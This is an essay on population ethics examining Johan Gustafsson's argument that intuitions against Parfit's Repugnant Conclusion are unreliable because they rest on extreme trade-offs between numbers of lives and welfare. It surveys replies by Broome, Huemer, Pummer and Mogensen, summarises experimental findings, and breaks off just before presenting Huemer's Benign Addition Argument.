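# Johan Gustafsson's Case Against Trusting Our Intuitions About the Repugnant Conclusion

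## The Repugnant Conclusion and the first doubts about the intuition against it

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, with lives of different quality. Its best-known problem is the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of people with excellent lives. Derek Parfit named it in 1984. It follows from one of the simplest views in the field, that more total welfare is better, and many philosophers reject that view because of it. In *Our intuitive grasp of the repugnant conclusion*, Johan E. Gustafsson (2022) argues that the intuition against the conclusion is unreliable. Earlier philosophers who attacked this intuition had mostly argued that nobody can picture populations of that size.

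### The total view and where it leads

According to the total view, or totalism, one population is better than another if and only if its sum of welfare is greater. Welfare here means how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Positive numbers stand for lives worth living, negative numbers for lives worse than nothing, and zero for the neutral level between them. The value of a population of n people is then

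V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

where each w is one person's lifetime welfare. If everyone has the same welfare, this shrinks to V = n × w.

Because V is the product of n and w, a large enough n will raise V above any given figure, however low w is, as long as w is above zero. Parfit (1984) stated the result in *Reasons and Persons*. However well life goes for everyone in a population of ten billion or more, one can imagine a far bigger population that would be better, other things being equal, even though the lives in it are barely worth living.

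Parfit labelled the two populations A and Z. Suppose that A has 10 billion people at welfare 100, for a total of 1 trillion, and that Z has 20 trillion people at welfare 0.1, for a total of 2 trillion. The total view ranks Z higher, and would do so for any Z with more than 10 trillion people. If the lives in Z were worse, Z would need more people to rank higher. At welfare 0.001, it would need more than a quadrillion. Parfit compared this to milk, since the greatest mass of milk might be in a heap of bottles that each hold one drop.

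A life can be barely worth living because its ecstasies just outweigh its agonies, or because it is drab throughout. Parfit asked his readers to imagine the drab kind. The proviso that other things are equal excludes injustice, since one can suppose a history in which nobody ever lived better than the people in Z. Parfit granted that no one could face this choice in practice, because finite resources would never yield the greatest total of welfare through a population like Z, but he still thought the comparison a fair test of principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* points out that the problem arises for any moral theory, utilitarian or not, on which welfare matters at least when all else is equal.

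### The objection, and what debunking does to it

The objection to the total view is short:

1. If the total view is true, Z is better than A.
2. Z is not better than A; intuitively, it is worse.
3. So the total view is false.

The first premise is arithmetic, so the argument's strength depends on the second. Parfit wrote that anyone convinced that Z is worse has strong grounds for resisting the total principle, and he called the conclusion "intrinsically repugnant". Huemer (*In Defence of Repugnance*, 2008) replied that opposition to the conclusion amounts to a bare appeal to intuition. A bare intuition, in his sense, is one that gets no significant support from other intuitions and that no satisfactory theory explains.

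An intuition, in this sense, is when something seems true to someone. Pummer (2013), in *Intuitions about large number cases*, distinguishes intuitions from beliefs. A convinced totalist may believe that Z is better even though it still seems worse. Moral philosophers commonly treat intuitions as evidence. Tännsjö (2020), in *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, describes the method as inference to the best explanation. An intuition supports a moral hypothesis that explains its content well and counts against one that conflicts with it. This is how the intuition that A is better came to count against total views.

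A debunking argument is meant to show that a belief or intuition comes from a process that would have produced it whether or not it was true. Tännsjö calls the corresponding check a credential test, in which one learns as much as possible about where an intuition came from. Some intuitions disappear during the test, while others persist but no longer count as evidence, just as a stick in water still looks bent to someone who knows optics.

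If the debunking succeeds, the second premise loses its support, though it may still be true. Tännsjö, who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion, concedes that losing the intuition against it does not leave us with the opposite intuition, that Z is better. A totalist who debunks the first intuition has therefore removed an objection to the total view but still needs a reason to hold it. Huemer believes he has one in his proof of the Repugnant Conclusion from three principles that most people accept.

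### Broome: theory where intuition gives out

Later writers on both sides quote Broome's statement of the doubt in *Weighing lives* (2004). His position is a form of large-number scepticism, the view that intuitions about cases with very large numbers deserve no trust because we cannot grasp such numbers. He wrote that even the best philosophers have no intuitive grasp of tens of billions of people, and that "these numbers are beyond intuition". By that standard, A is already near the limit of what we can grasp, and Z in the example above is 2,000 times as large.

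Broome's reason is that good intuitions come from experience. The first bridge builders could judge a log by eye because they had handled wood and stone for years. When their successors began to span broad rivers with steel and concrete, they could no longer trust their eyes and had to calculate. The cables of a suspension bridge, for example, look much too thin for the load. Broome argued that moral intuitions likewise develop from dealing with the few people we meet in ordinary life. They provide a starting point, but for huge populations we have to build a theory and rely on it instead.

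Broome himself points out a weakness in the analogy. A collapsed bridge exposes a bad calculation, but nothing comparable exposes a mistake in moral theory. He concludes that moral theorists must be exceptionally careful. Moral theory also lacks engineering's track record. Engineers prefer theory to the eye because bridges built by theory have stood. Moral theorists start from the same homely intuitions, and their rival theories extend those intuitions to Z in different directions. So even if Broome is right to set the intuition aside, it remains open which theory should take its place.

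Peter Vallentyne describes the theory in Broome's book as a version of utilitarianism with a vague positive threshold. Adding a life above that level makes things better, and adding one below it makes things worse. Unlike plain totalism, this theory avoids the extreme forms of the Repugnant Conclusion, though perhaps not all forms. In *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy* (2025), Broome wrote that denying the conclusion is not implausible, and argued that one of Parfit's later routes to it is invalid. That route goes from A through ever larger populations with ever lower welfare, each better than the last, but Broome argues that welfare might level off before it gets as low as lives barely worth living. He grants that some versions of utilitarianism imply the conclusion. One can evidently distrust the intuition against Z without ranking Z above A.

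Parfit anticipated a version of this worry. He compared Z with the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary being that gains so much from every resource that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone else to it. Parfit agreed that nobody can imagine, even dimly, a life a million times as much worth living as the luckiest human life, and that this weakens Nozick's example. But he thought we can imagine Z, by imagining a life barely worth living, then many such lives, then very many.

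Parfit's reply shows that we can understand the description of Z, since that only requires knowing that 20 trillion is a great many people. But weighing Z against A by intuition also requires some sense of how many that is, so the reply leaves our ability to do this in doubt. Pummer, a critic of large-number scepticism, notes that sceptics accept that seven billion mild pains are worse than a hundred thousand, because this follows from the principle that more pains are worse, without our having to imagine them. They doubt our intuitions when an enormous number on one side has to make up for a large difference in quality on the other, as it does with A and Z.

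### Huemer's list of distorting factors

Where Broome has one reason for distrust, Huemer has four. He also tries to show which way the errors lean.

Huemer begins with an egoistic bias. People who compare A with Z tend to imagine living in each and ask which they would prefer, which is naturally A. Huemer objects that this way of judging ignores by design how many people there are, so it cannot settle whether numbers matter. An example from Parfit illustrates the problem, though he used it against a different target. Ten innocent people suffer agony for fifty years in one hell, while ten million people suffer equally great agony for fifty years minus a day in another. Anyone certain to end up in one of them should, for their own sake, choose the second, even though it is plainly the worse outcome.

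Huemer reports a fairer self-interested question suggested by Tännsjö: would one rather have a small chance of living in A, and otherwise no life at all, or the certainty of living in Z? With the populations above, the chance would be 1 in 2,000, so the expected welfare would be 0.05 for A and 0.1 for Z. However, egoistic bias can hardly explain the intuition fully, since Parfit rejected this method of judging outright and still found the conclusion very hard to accept. Huemer would answer that the preference can influence the judgement even of someone who knows it is irrelevant.

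Huemer next discusses a bias about large numbers, a point he credits to Broome. He retells a joke about a man at an astronomy lecture who panics on hearing that the sun will burn out in five billion years, then calms down when the lecturer repeats the figure, because he had thought it was five million. Huemer argues that all big numbers above some fairly low level feel much alike, so our feelings about an imagined world closely follow its average welfare and hardly respond to its population. This adds to Broome's point, because if Z's whole advantage lies in its numbers, people who barely register numbers will lean towards A whether or not A is better.

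People also misjudge how small quantities compound. Huemer cites a 1978 study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in which people said they were more willing to wear seatbelts after hearing the lifetime risk of injury than after hearing the risk per trip. He also asks how thick a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick would be after fifty folds. Most people guess less than a hundred feet, he says, but the answer is about 18 million miles. The seatbelt study is the better parallel, because each extra life in Z adds the same small amount, while each fold doubles the thickness. The folding example shows that people misjudge exponential growth, which comparing A with Z doesn't involve.

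Huemer's remaining example under this heading is the common belief that one death is worse than any number of mild headaches. Following the philosopher Alastair Norcross, he argues that if this were right, one death should also outweigh any amount of inconvenience, and governments should drastically lower speed limits, which few people want. The example shows a conflict between what people say about trade-offs and what they accept in practice, but this conflict is not obviously a mistake in adding up.

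Lastly, Huemer thinks that people underrate low-quality lives. Judging any realistic life means weighing many different kinds of goods and evils, and one could easily mistake a life with a welfare of −1 for one at 2, or the reverse. Imagining a life of uniform mild pleasure doesn't solve this problem, because people then also imagine boredom and meaninglessness, which the example was supposed to leave out. In Z, misjudging each person's welfare by only 0.2, as −0.1 instead of 0.1, turns 2 trillion units of good into 2 trillion units of bad. Someone who makes that error is right to recoil from the world they are imagining, but they are not imagining Z. Tännsjö goes further and suggests that lives in Z may resemble ordinary lives in well-ordered countries. Huemer notes that some people find this claim much more plausible than others do.

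Apart from the seatbelt study, these are all arguments about what could distort a judgement. Huemer does not measure how much any of the four factors contributes to the preference for A. His case doesn't rest entirely on them, since a plausible account of the error is one of five considerations that he thinks favour revising an intuition. The others are that the intuition conflicts with firm and widely shared intuitions, that there are several independent arguments against it, that it is bare, and that the contrary view has a natural theoretical explanation. None of the five is decisive alone. Mogensen (2022) disputes what both Huemer and Broome say about large numbers.

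### The same trade-off with fewer people

A more immediate problem for a doubt that rests on large numbers alone is that we can restate the example with much smaller ones. If we divide both populations by ten billion, A becomes one person at welfare 100 and Z becomes 2,000 people at 0.1. The totals are 100 and 200, so the total view still favours the larger group. Ten excellent lives would be matched against 20,000 poor ones, roughly a football crowd. Pummer thinks that most people have a fairly decent grasp of numbers under 1,000, and that some football fans arguably have a decent grasp of how many people fill a stadium.

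This case differs from Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, which starts with ten billion people. But the total view also implies that the 2,000 poor lives are better than the one excellent life, and a critic can repeat the objection with these smaller numbers. If someone still finds the one excellent life better, Broome cannot reply that the numbers are too large for intuition to handle. This is less of a problem for Huemer, because a person can prefer to be the one at welfare 100, or misjudge a life at 0.1, however few people are involved. Huemer's own example compares a million people at 100 with 100 million at 3, which is far smaller than Parfit's case but still too large to picture.

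*The Repugnant Conclusion and intuitions about large number cases* (Jacobsson 2019), a bachelor's thesis at Lund University, suggests for this reason that Broome may struggle to defend the total view against versions with smaller numbers. Gustafsson avoids this difficulty because he attributes the intuition's unreliability to the extreme trade-off between the number of lives and their quality, which is just as extreme with 2,000 people as with 20 trillion.

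## Gustafsson's argument: the trouble lies in extreme trade-offs

An extreme trade-off sets a very large gain on one dimension against a very large loss on another. In going from A to Z, the gain is in the number of people and the loss is in each person's welfare. Jacobsson reports that Gustafsson attributes the trouble to such trade-offs.

Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023) describe the argument differently. In *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, they cite Gustafsson, Broome and Huemer together for the claim that people struggle to grasp very large numbers and to grasp how many small values add up to a very large one. But that is one footnote covering three works, and the part about small values fits the trade-off diagnosis well. Jacobsson's thesis is the better guide to what is distinctive in Gustafsson's proposal, because its second part discusses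 the proposal and contrasts it directly with Broome's. The thesis dates from 2019, however, so it presumably describes an earlier version of Gustafsson's 2022 chapter. The reconstruction below relies on Jacobsson's report, not the chapter itself, and its numerical examples are illustrations.

### The argument in steps

1. To judge by intuition whether Z is better than A, one has to weigh a very large gain in the number of lives against a very large loss in welfare per life.
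2. Intuitions about such extreme trade-offs are unreliable, however many or few people there are.
3. An unreliable intuition is weak evidence.
4. So the intuition that Z is worse than A is weak evidence against the total view.

Step 1 describes the case, and every debunking argument needs something like step 3. That leaves step 2 to do most of the work. Broome would put a claim about the size of the populations in its place, and the two claims cast doubt on different comparisons:

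| Comparison | Totals | Doubt about large numbers | Doubt about extreme trade-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion people at 100, or 12 billion at 90 | 1 trillion, 1.08 trillion | Applies | Does not apply |
| 1 person at 100, or 1,001 people at 0.1 | 100, 100.1 | Does not apply | Applies |
| A or Z | 1 trillion, 2 trillion | Applies | Applies |

An example from Chappell and colleagues gives some support to Gustafsson's version. They write that almost everyone would agree that our world of about eight billion people is better than a world with only one person and a slightly higher average welfare. So intuition doesn't always fail when numbers are huge. But this case is easy, because the gain in numbers is enormous and the loss in welfare is slight. A vague sense that there are many more people is enough to get the right answer, whether there are a hundred or eight billion. With A and Z, the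 gain and the loss are both enormous. The total view's answer depends on how they compare, and a vague sense of each isn't enough to judge which is larger.

### One excellent life against a thousand poor ones

Suppose the choice is between one person at welfare 100 and 1,001 people at welfare 0.1 each. The second group's total is 100.1, so the total view ranks it higher. Most of us have seen about a thousand people gathered in one place, such as at a large school. But welfare per person is still lower by a factor of a thousand, so Gustafsson's diagnosis still applies.

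The example is a slightly unfair test, though, because it is nearly a tie. The larger group's total is higher by only 0.1, the welfare of one of its members, and nobody could detect that difference by intuition. If the group had 20,000 people at 0.1, its total would be 2,000, twenty times that of the one excellent life. Many people who reject the Repugnant Conclusion would presumably still choose the one life, and some would do so however large the group became.

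Someone who thinks that no number of poor lives could be enough doesn't seem to be estimating a total, so it is less clear that bad estimates explain their view. A defender of the diagnosis could answer that nobody has an intuition about every number. We imagine a few crowds of different sizes, find that the excellent life seems better each time, and generalise. If our intuition about each of those crowds is unreliable, so is the generalisation. This reply works only if the conviction comes from such cases. It would not persuade someone who has a separate reason to think that excellent lives contain goods of a kind that poor lives can't add up to.

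### Small errors about poor lives

Extreme trade-offs may make intuition unreliable because our judgements of individual lives have a margin of error. Jacobsson lists "margin of error" among the thesis's keywords, which suggests that the idea has some role in the dispute, though Gustafsson may not rely on it. Huemer had already pointed out that people can mistake a slightly good life for a slightly bad one. Some arithmetic shows why such mistakes matter much more for Z than for A.

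Suppose that people can judge how well a life goes to within 0.5 units, which would be remarkably precise on a scale where an excellent life is 100. They might then take a life in Z, whose true welfare is 0.1, to be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.6. Since Z has 20 trillion people, its total welfare could seem to be anywhere from minus 8 trillion to plus 12 trillion. The same error about A, which has 10 billion people at 100, gives a total between 995 billion and 1.005 trillion. People would therefore misjudge A's total by at most half a per cent, but might think Z's total is negative when it is positive.

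In general, if n people each have welfare w, and the judgement of each life is off by e, then

error in the total ÷ true total = (n × e) ÷ (n × w) = e ÷ w

The number of people cancels out, so the relative error depends only on the size of the mistake relative to the welfare of the life, and it becomes huge as w approaches zero. It is just as large for 1,001 people at 0.1, whose total could seem to be anything from about −400 to 601. On this explanation, low welfare makes the judgement fragile, and large numbers are involved because it takes a great many such lives to rival A.

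Someone using this method would have to judge each life to within about 0.05 units to be sure of ranking A and Z as the total view does. That is one two-thousandth of the distance between a neutral life and an excellent one, and it is hard to believe that anyone can judge how well a life goes that precisely.

This calculation assumes that the error is the same for every life. The assumption fits how people judge Z. They imagine one typical life, or perhaps a few, and suppose there are very many like it, so a mistake about the typical life carries over to all of them. If someone could instead judge all 20 trillion lives separately and made independent mistakes, some too high and some too low, the mistakes would almost entirely cancel.

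People can misjudge the welfare of the lives in Z even though the example stipulates that it is 0.1, because their intuitions respond to the life they imagine and not to the figure. A totalist who just multiplies 0.1 by 20 trillion doesn't make this error. Chappell and colleagues mention an argument by Hutchinson that some influential descriptions of Z, such as lives with no goods except muzak and potatoes, describe lives that are not worth living. If philosophers can disagree about whether the lives in a standard example are above or below zero, an error of half a unit doesn't seem far-fetched.

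Still, errors of this kind could go in either direction. They would explain why an intuition about Z deserves little trust, but not why so many people share it. Jacobsson presses Gustafsson on this point.

### How far the distrust extends

If step 2 is right, it applies to more than A and Z. Chappell and colleagues point out that the total view also implies what Arrhenius called the Very Repugnant Conclusion, that enough lives barely worth living can outweigh any number of additional lives of extreme misery. A billion people at welfare −100 would add up to −100 billion, and slightly more than a trillion people at 0.1 would outweigh them. This is another extreme trade-off, so a totalist could use the same argument to discount the horror it provokes. Some readers will welcome that, while others will suspect that the argument discounts too much. Few people are as confident that Z is worse than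 A as they are that a larger number of drab lives cannot make up for a billion miserable ones.

The diagnosis doesn't cast doubt on our intuitions about milder comparisons, which also helps totalists, though less obviously. Parfit's mere addition paradox leads to the Repugnant Conclusion in small steps, without assuming the total view. Chappell and colleagues present it with three worlds. Everyone in A has very high welfare. A+ has a population just like A's, plus a second group of the same size whose lives are slightly worse but still good. B has as many people as A+, and its average welfare is slightly higher than A+'s but lower than A's. A+ seems no worse than A, since it only adds people with good lives and harms nobody. B seems better than A+, because its total welfare is higher and more equally distributed. It follows that B is better than A, and repeating these steps eventually leads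 to Z.

Suppose A has ten people at 100, the extra group in A+ has ten people at 80, and B has twenty people at 92. Each round then doubles the population and lowers welfare by 8 per cent. Welfare falls below 0.1 after 83 rounds, when the population is roughly 1 followed by 26 zeros.

No single round involves an extreme trade-off. Someone who distrusts intuition only about extreme trade-offs can therefore trust it at every step while still distrusting its rejection of the conclusion the steps lead to. Someone who distrusts intuitions about large numbers is in a weaker position, because the population passes ten billion after 30 rounds, and from then on they have to rely on the general principles behind the steps.

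Small doubts can also accumulate. Someone who was 99 per cent sure of each round would be only about 43 per cent sure of all 83 if the doubts were independent. They probably are not, since every round appeals to the same two ideas about adding good lives and sharing welfare more equally. Anyone who accepts both ideas without restriction has little reason to stop at a particular round. A more promising way to resist is to question whether A and A+ are comparable in the way the argument requires. As Chappell and colleagues note, B could be better than A+ while neither is better or worse than A.

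### The critical-range view of 2020

Gustafsson himself defended a theory that allows this reply. His paper *Population Axiology and the Possibility of a Fourth Category of Absolute Value* appeared in 2020, two years before the chapter. In its abstract on PhilArchive, he describes critical-range utilitarianism as a variant of total utilitarianism that can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

The simplest way to understand the theory is to begin with a single critical level, c. Instead of adding up everyone's welfare, one adds up how far each person is above or below c:

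V(c) = (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c)

With c at zero, this is the total view. If c is well above 0.1, each life in Z lowers Z's value, and the Repugnant Conclusion no longer follows. But then a small population of tortured people can rank above a large enough population whose lives are worth living but fall below c. Philosophers call this the Sadistic Conclusion, and many find it at least as bad as the Repugnant Conclusion.

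A critical-range theory uses a range of levels instead. One population is better than another only if it has the higher value of V(c) for every c in the range. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 10. At c = 0, Z's value is 2 trillion and A's is 1 trillion. At c = 10, A's value is 900 billion and Z's is minus 198 trillion. Neither population has the higher value throughout the range, so neither is better. The theory treats them as incomparable rather than equally good.

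Philosophers usually assume that a life must be good, bad or neutral for the person living it. Gustafsson argues for adding a fourth category, "undistinguished", and places the lives in the critical range there. Chappell and colleagues describe this as a kind of blur in the value of a life, which a sufficiently good or bad life can overcome. Without the fourth category, some lives in the range would be good for the people living them, and a large enough population of such lives would be incomparable even with a population of terrible ones. Gustafsson avoids this result, called the Weak Sadistic Conclusion, by denying that those lives are good.

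His view does allow a large enough population of people just above the range to be better than A. With the range given earlier, these people would have a welfare of, say, 10.1, and slightly more than 9 trillion of them would be enough. Gustafsson doesn't find this repugnant, because even the worst good lives would then be far better than any bad life.

The paper and the later argument are logically compatible, even though the paper treats avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion as an advantage and the argument undermines the intuition that makes it one. A philosopher can work out the best theory that avoids a conclusion and separately doubt whether we have good grounds for avoiding it. The difference doesn't seem to reflect a change of mind, because Jacobsson was already discussing Gustafsson's proposal in 2019, before the paper came out in its journal.

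The trade-off argument helps the critical-range view in one respect. Chappell and colleagues object that the view makes A and Z incomparable, so it can't accommodate the intuition that A is strictly better. If that intuition is weak evidence, the objection is less serious. But the same argument also weakens a main reason for preferring a critical range to the simpler total view. Support for the critical range would then have to come from independent reasons to accept incomparability, such as the thought that adding a person with a mediocre life makes the world neither better nor worse.

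### The statement of 2021

Between the paper and the chapter, Gustafsson joined 28 other researchers in a short statement. Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021) argued in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* that a theory of population ethics need not avoid the conclusion to be adequate, and that avoiding it should no longer be the field's central goal. Broome, Tännsjö and MacAskill also signed. The signatories had different reasons. Some believe that the Repugnant Conclusion is true, others are unsure but regard it as one consideration among many, and a few doubt that it makes sense at all.

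The statement is weaker than the conclusion of the trade-off argument. Someone can accept it and still regard the intuition against Z as good evidence, provided that other evidence could outweigh it. A strong reason to take this position is that Arrhenius and others have proved that no theory can satisfy every principle that seems compelling in population ethics. Any theory will therefore have some implication that looks unacceptable, and it would be arbitrary to reject a theory automatically because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. Someone who reasons this way still counts the Repugnant Conclusion as evidence against the total view, and Gustafsson's argument, if it succeeds, weakens that evidence.

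## The case for trusting the intuition, and the points in dispute

Most published defences of the intuition respond to the older doubt, which concerns large numbers. They are also relevant to Gustafsson's argument, because some of them start from judgements he has reason to distrust.

### Do we need to grasp the numbers?

Pummer instead considers whether any number of mild hangnail pains, each lasting a minute and felt by a different person, could be worse than one person suffering two years of excruciating torture. Many people think not. Large-number sceptics reply that nobody can picture enough hangnails to judge. Pummer grants this and asks what people would think if they could picture that many.

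Pummer extrapolates from amounts of pain we can imagine. A year has about 525,000 minutes, and we can roughly imagine a year of mild pain, so we can compare the torture with 4 years of hangnail pain, then 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128. Pummer argues that if some huge number of hangnails would eventually seem worse, our confidence that the torture is worse should fall as we approach that number. For many people it doesn't fall at all. Pummer infers that the torture would still seem worse to them if they could imagine any number of hangnails, and that this gives them a reason to believe it is worse. Pummer says most of the argument also applies to the Repugnant Conclusion.

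An opponent can try the same argument in reverse. Ten thousand hangnail pains may seem worse than one second of torture, 20,000 worse than two seconds, and so on. At that rate, about 630 billion hangnail pains, which add up to 1.2 million years, would be worse than two years of torture. Pummer replies that many people lose confidence in this series once the torture lasts minutes or hours, long before the numbers become unimaginable.

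The original series may stop too far short of the tipping point to show anything. If the tipping point were 1.2 million years, 128 years would be about a hundredth of one per cent of the way there, and a stadium of 50,000 people with a year of pain each would be only 4 per cent. We might not notice so small a loss of confidence. The argument is stronger for the small-number version of the Repugnant Conclusion, where the tipping point on the total view is just over 1,000 people and we can imagine much larger crowds.

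That is a serious problem for Broome but not for Gustafsson. Pummer assumes that our intuitions about the smaller comparisons are reliable apart from the worry about large numbers. But two years of torture against 128 years of hangnail pain is already an extreme trade-off, because it weighs a great difference in intensity against tens of millions of pains. If such trade-offs mislead us, they do so at every point in the series, so our steady confidence doesn't show that we are right.

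Mogensen (2022), in *Against Large Number Scepticism*, disputes the evidence that we handle large numbers badly. The abstract names Broome, Huemer, Joshua Greene and Adam Cureton as opponents but doesn't mention Gustafsson. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Mogensen discussed several of the arguments, including Broome's suggestion that people resist the theory of evolution because they can't grasp how much time natural selection has had. Mogensen replied that creationists have long argued about the age of the Earth, which would be pointless if they thought no amount of time could be enough for natural selection.

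Mogensen responds similarly to Huemer's joke about the man who fears the sun will burn out in five million years, but not in five billion. He thinks the joke works because of how we feel about the distant future. If a war between the United States and China were certain, most of us would be far more alarmed to hear that it would kill five billion people than five million. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that this comparison is flawed because five billion deaths would also mean that each of us had a two-in-three chance of dying.

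The best-known evidence concerns scope insensitivity, the tendency of people's valuations to rise far less than proportionally with the quantity at stake. William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups how much their households would pay each year to stop birds drowning in waste-oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Mogensen notes that respondents also read what share of the bird population was at risk, about 2 per cent even for the largest number, so they may have been reacting to small percentages. In another study, by Peter Diamond and colleagues, people would pay about the same to protect one, two or three wilderness areas out of 57, even though the difference between one and three is easy to grasp.

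If people neglect quantity even when the numbers are tiny, the size of the numbers can't be the whole explanation. This counts against Broome's diagnosis, but it doesn't help someone who trusts the intuition about Z, because the neglect remains. Wiblin said he remained a large-number sceptic, with "large" meaning two or more. In his view, people picture one bird and base what they would pay on that. Mogensen objected that people do think it more important to save five lives than one. The bird study also gave each group only one number, whereas anyone comparing A with Z sees both populations together.

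Mogensen's chapter also considers the mind's core number systems, of which psychologists usually describe two. One keeps exact track of up to three or four objects, and the other produces estimates that get rougher as numbers grow. Mogensen accepts that both have well-established limits but denies that these discredit the intuition. The limits begin far below ten billion, so if they were enough to disqualify a judgement about Z, they would also cast doubt on ordinary judgements about a few hundred people.

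### Why would the errors all favour A?

Jacobsson raises an objection that is more serious for Gustafsson than for Broome. Our judgements about A and Z regularly favour A, and Jacobsson argues that Gustafsson has to explain this regularity, which seems difficult for at least one version of the Repugnant Conclusion. Broome can point to people's weak sense of numbers, but Gustafsson can't simply use that explanation for a case with 2,000 people.

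He could, however, appeal to a bias that has a direction. As an illustration, suppose that people's sense of a population's value grows with the number of people raised to the power 0.6, so that a crowd a thousand times as large seems to matter only about 63 times as much:

felt value = n^0.6 × w

One person at 100 then has a felt value of 100, and 2,000 people at 0.1 have a felt value of about 10. The proportions are the same for ten billion and 20 trillion people, so A comes out ahead by the same margin. Yet 12 billion people at 90 have a slightly higher felt value than ten billion at 100, as they should on the total view. A bias like this would leave mild comparisons intact and distort extreme ones, always in favour of A, regardless of the absolute numbers. The trade-off diagnosis requires such a bias, but the formula is speculative, and whether people judge this way is an empirical question.

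*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus, Mogensen and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. Most of the relevant studies used a happiness scale from −100 to +100, with zero as neutral, and participants rated pairs of civilisations from 1 (strongly favouring one) to 7 (strongly favouring the other). The instructions ruled out overpopulation and resource shortages.

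One study asked 825 people to compare civilisations with equal total welfare. Those who saw happy civilisations compared 4,000 people at +60 with 6,000 at +40. A totalist would answer 4, meaning no preference, but the average answer was 2.35, clearly in favour of the smaller, happier group. The average was 2.23 with millions of people and 2.25 with billions, so the preference for higher average welfare hardly depends on population size. Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to explain it. Only 35 per cent correctly calculated the total for the smaller happy group, but the people who got all the check questions right showed the same pattern.

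In a study with 461 people, the smaller civilisation always had 1,000 members at +100. Half the participants were told to follow their gut reaction and half to think long and hard. The averages for happy civilisations were:

| Larger civilisation | Gut reaction | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at 90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 people at 70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 people at 50 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
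| 1 million people at 50 | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion people at 50 | 2.91 | 3.55 |

Answers below 4 favour the smaller civilisation. A billion people at level 50 have 500,000 times the total welfare of 1,000 people at level 100, yet participants still leaned towards the 1,000. Reflection moved the average answers towards totalism, but not past the midpoint at level 50. Lives at level 50 are also far better than barely worth living. Caviola and colleagues think people would probably also prefer the smaller civilisation to an extremely large one at +1, though they didn't test this.

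The results fit the formula above badly. With an exponent of 0.6, 100,000 people at 50 should seem almost eight times as good as 1,000 people at 100. To make the 1,000 seem better than a billion at 50, the exponent would have to be below about 0.05. But a bias that strong would also distort mild comparisons, ranking ten billion people at 100 above 12 billion at 90. The results are average ratings, though, and no individual has to follow any such formula. Caviola and colleagues suggest instead that people want a minimum average level and won't accept a larger total if the average falls below it.

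In a study of 789 people, population size affected how participants chose between two equally happy civilisations, one ten times the size of the other. They preferred 10,000 people to 1,000 (5.12, where higher answers favour the larger group), preferred ten million to one million less strongly (4.33), and slightly preferred one billion to ten billion (3.71). This seems to support Broome. But when the civilisations were unhappy, participants' preference for the smaller one grew stronger as the numbers rose, which is hard to explain if people simply can't grasp large numbers. Some participants mentioned overcrowding despite the instructions.

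A focus on averages can lead to plain mistakes. In another study, 482 people compared a world of 1,000 very happy or very unhappy people with a world that had the same 1,000 plus 1,000 others at a milder level. In the unhappy version, participants tended to prefer the world with the extra sufferers, even when the extra people were at −90 and the original ones at −100. Adding them raises the average slightly but also adds 1,000 terrible lives. When the researchers asked about such additions in the abstract, participants called them bad.

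This gives Gustafsson an answer to Jacobsson, but it also raises two problems for him. People err in a particular direction, by attending more to average welfare than to totals. This habit could do the most harm in extreme trade-offs, where averages and totals diverge most. But it also appears in mild trade-offs, so the trouble isn't confined to extreme ones, as Gustafsson's diagnosis suggests it is. Preferring higher averages also isn't always an error. We have independent grounds for calling it one in cases with extra sufferers, but a critic of totalism will say that people comparing A and Z are responding correctly to the quality of the lives.

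The effect of reflection is suggestive but doesn't settle the matter. Caviola and colleagues say they aren't claiming that totalism is the more rational view. The questions gave each person's happiness, but participants had to multiply it by the population to get the total, so the average was easier to see. If the total had been easier to see, gut reactions might have favoured it.

### Do we misjudge lives barely worth living?

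Tännsjö suggests that lives in Z resemble ordinary privileged lives. If he is right, we should imagine Z as trillions of people with jobs, friends, illnesses and disappointments. On this view, we recoil from Z because we picture something worse.

Some evidence suggests that people set a high bar for a worthwhile life. Caviola and colleagues asked 474 people about the balance of extreme happiness, like falling in love, and extreme unhappiness, like torture. Some of them considered a world in which everyone has the same mixture of the two. On average, they said people would have to be happy about 75 per cent of the time for it to be better that the world existed than not. In a later study, people still wanted more happiness than suffering even when they took the two to be equally intense.

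Anyone with this standard will reject a life whose ecstasies only just outweigh its agonies, which is one of the two ways a life can be barely worth living. They will then see Z as trillions of lives that should not have been lived. They may be right that suffering counts for more than happiness, but then a life barely worth living must contain more happiness than they imagined, and Z is better than it seemed.

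People also misplace the neutral point. In the study with the civilisation of 1,000, the researchers excluded 159 people who couldn't say how someone at level zero would feel, although the instructions had explained it. Of these, 96 thought the person would be extremely unhappy. Caviola and colleagues find a similar problem in earlier work by Starmans and Bloom, in which most people preferred one person at level 5 to fifteen people at level 1. The scale labelled level 1 "very sad", so participants may reasonably have taken those fifteen lives to be below neutral.

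None of this depends on how many people there are, so it helps Gustafsson with the small-number version and gives him another source of errors that favour A. But Tännsjö's suggestion fits poorly with the trade-off diagnosis. If an ordinary privileged life has a welfare of 0.1, a life at 100 is a thousand times as far above neutral. We have never met anyone like that, so our picture of A becomes as doubtful as our picture of Z. If excellent human lives are instead only a few times better than ordinary ones, the drop in welfare from A to Z is modest, and the trade-off is no longer extreme in the way Gustafsson's argument requires.

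The philosopher Christopher Cowie argues that our idea of a life barely worth living is too unclear for either side to draw conclusions from it. A critic of totalism could reply that we can imagine such a life by starting with a neutral life and adding a single pleasant afternoon. But we would first need to recognise a neutral life. If Cowie is right, the intuition loses its force for two thousand lives as much as for trillions, but Tännsjö also can't reassure us by saying what those lives are like.

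### What remains without the intuition

The positive case that Huemer makes for the Repugnant Conclusion includes a proof, which he adapts from Parfit and calls the Benign Addition Argument. It compares three worlds:

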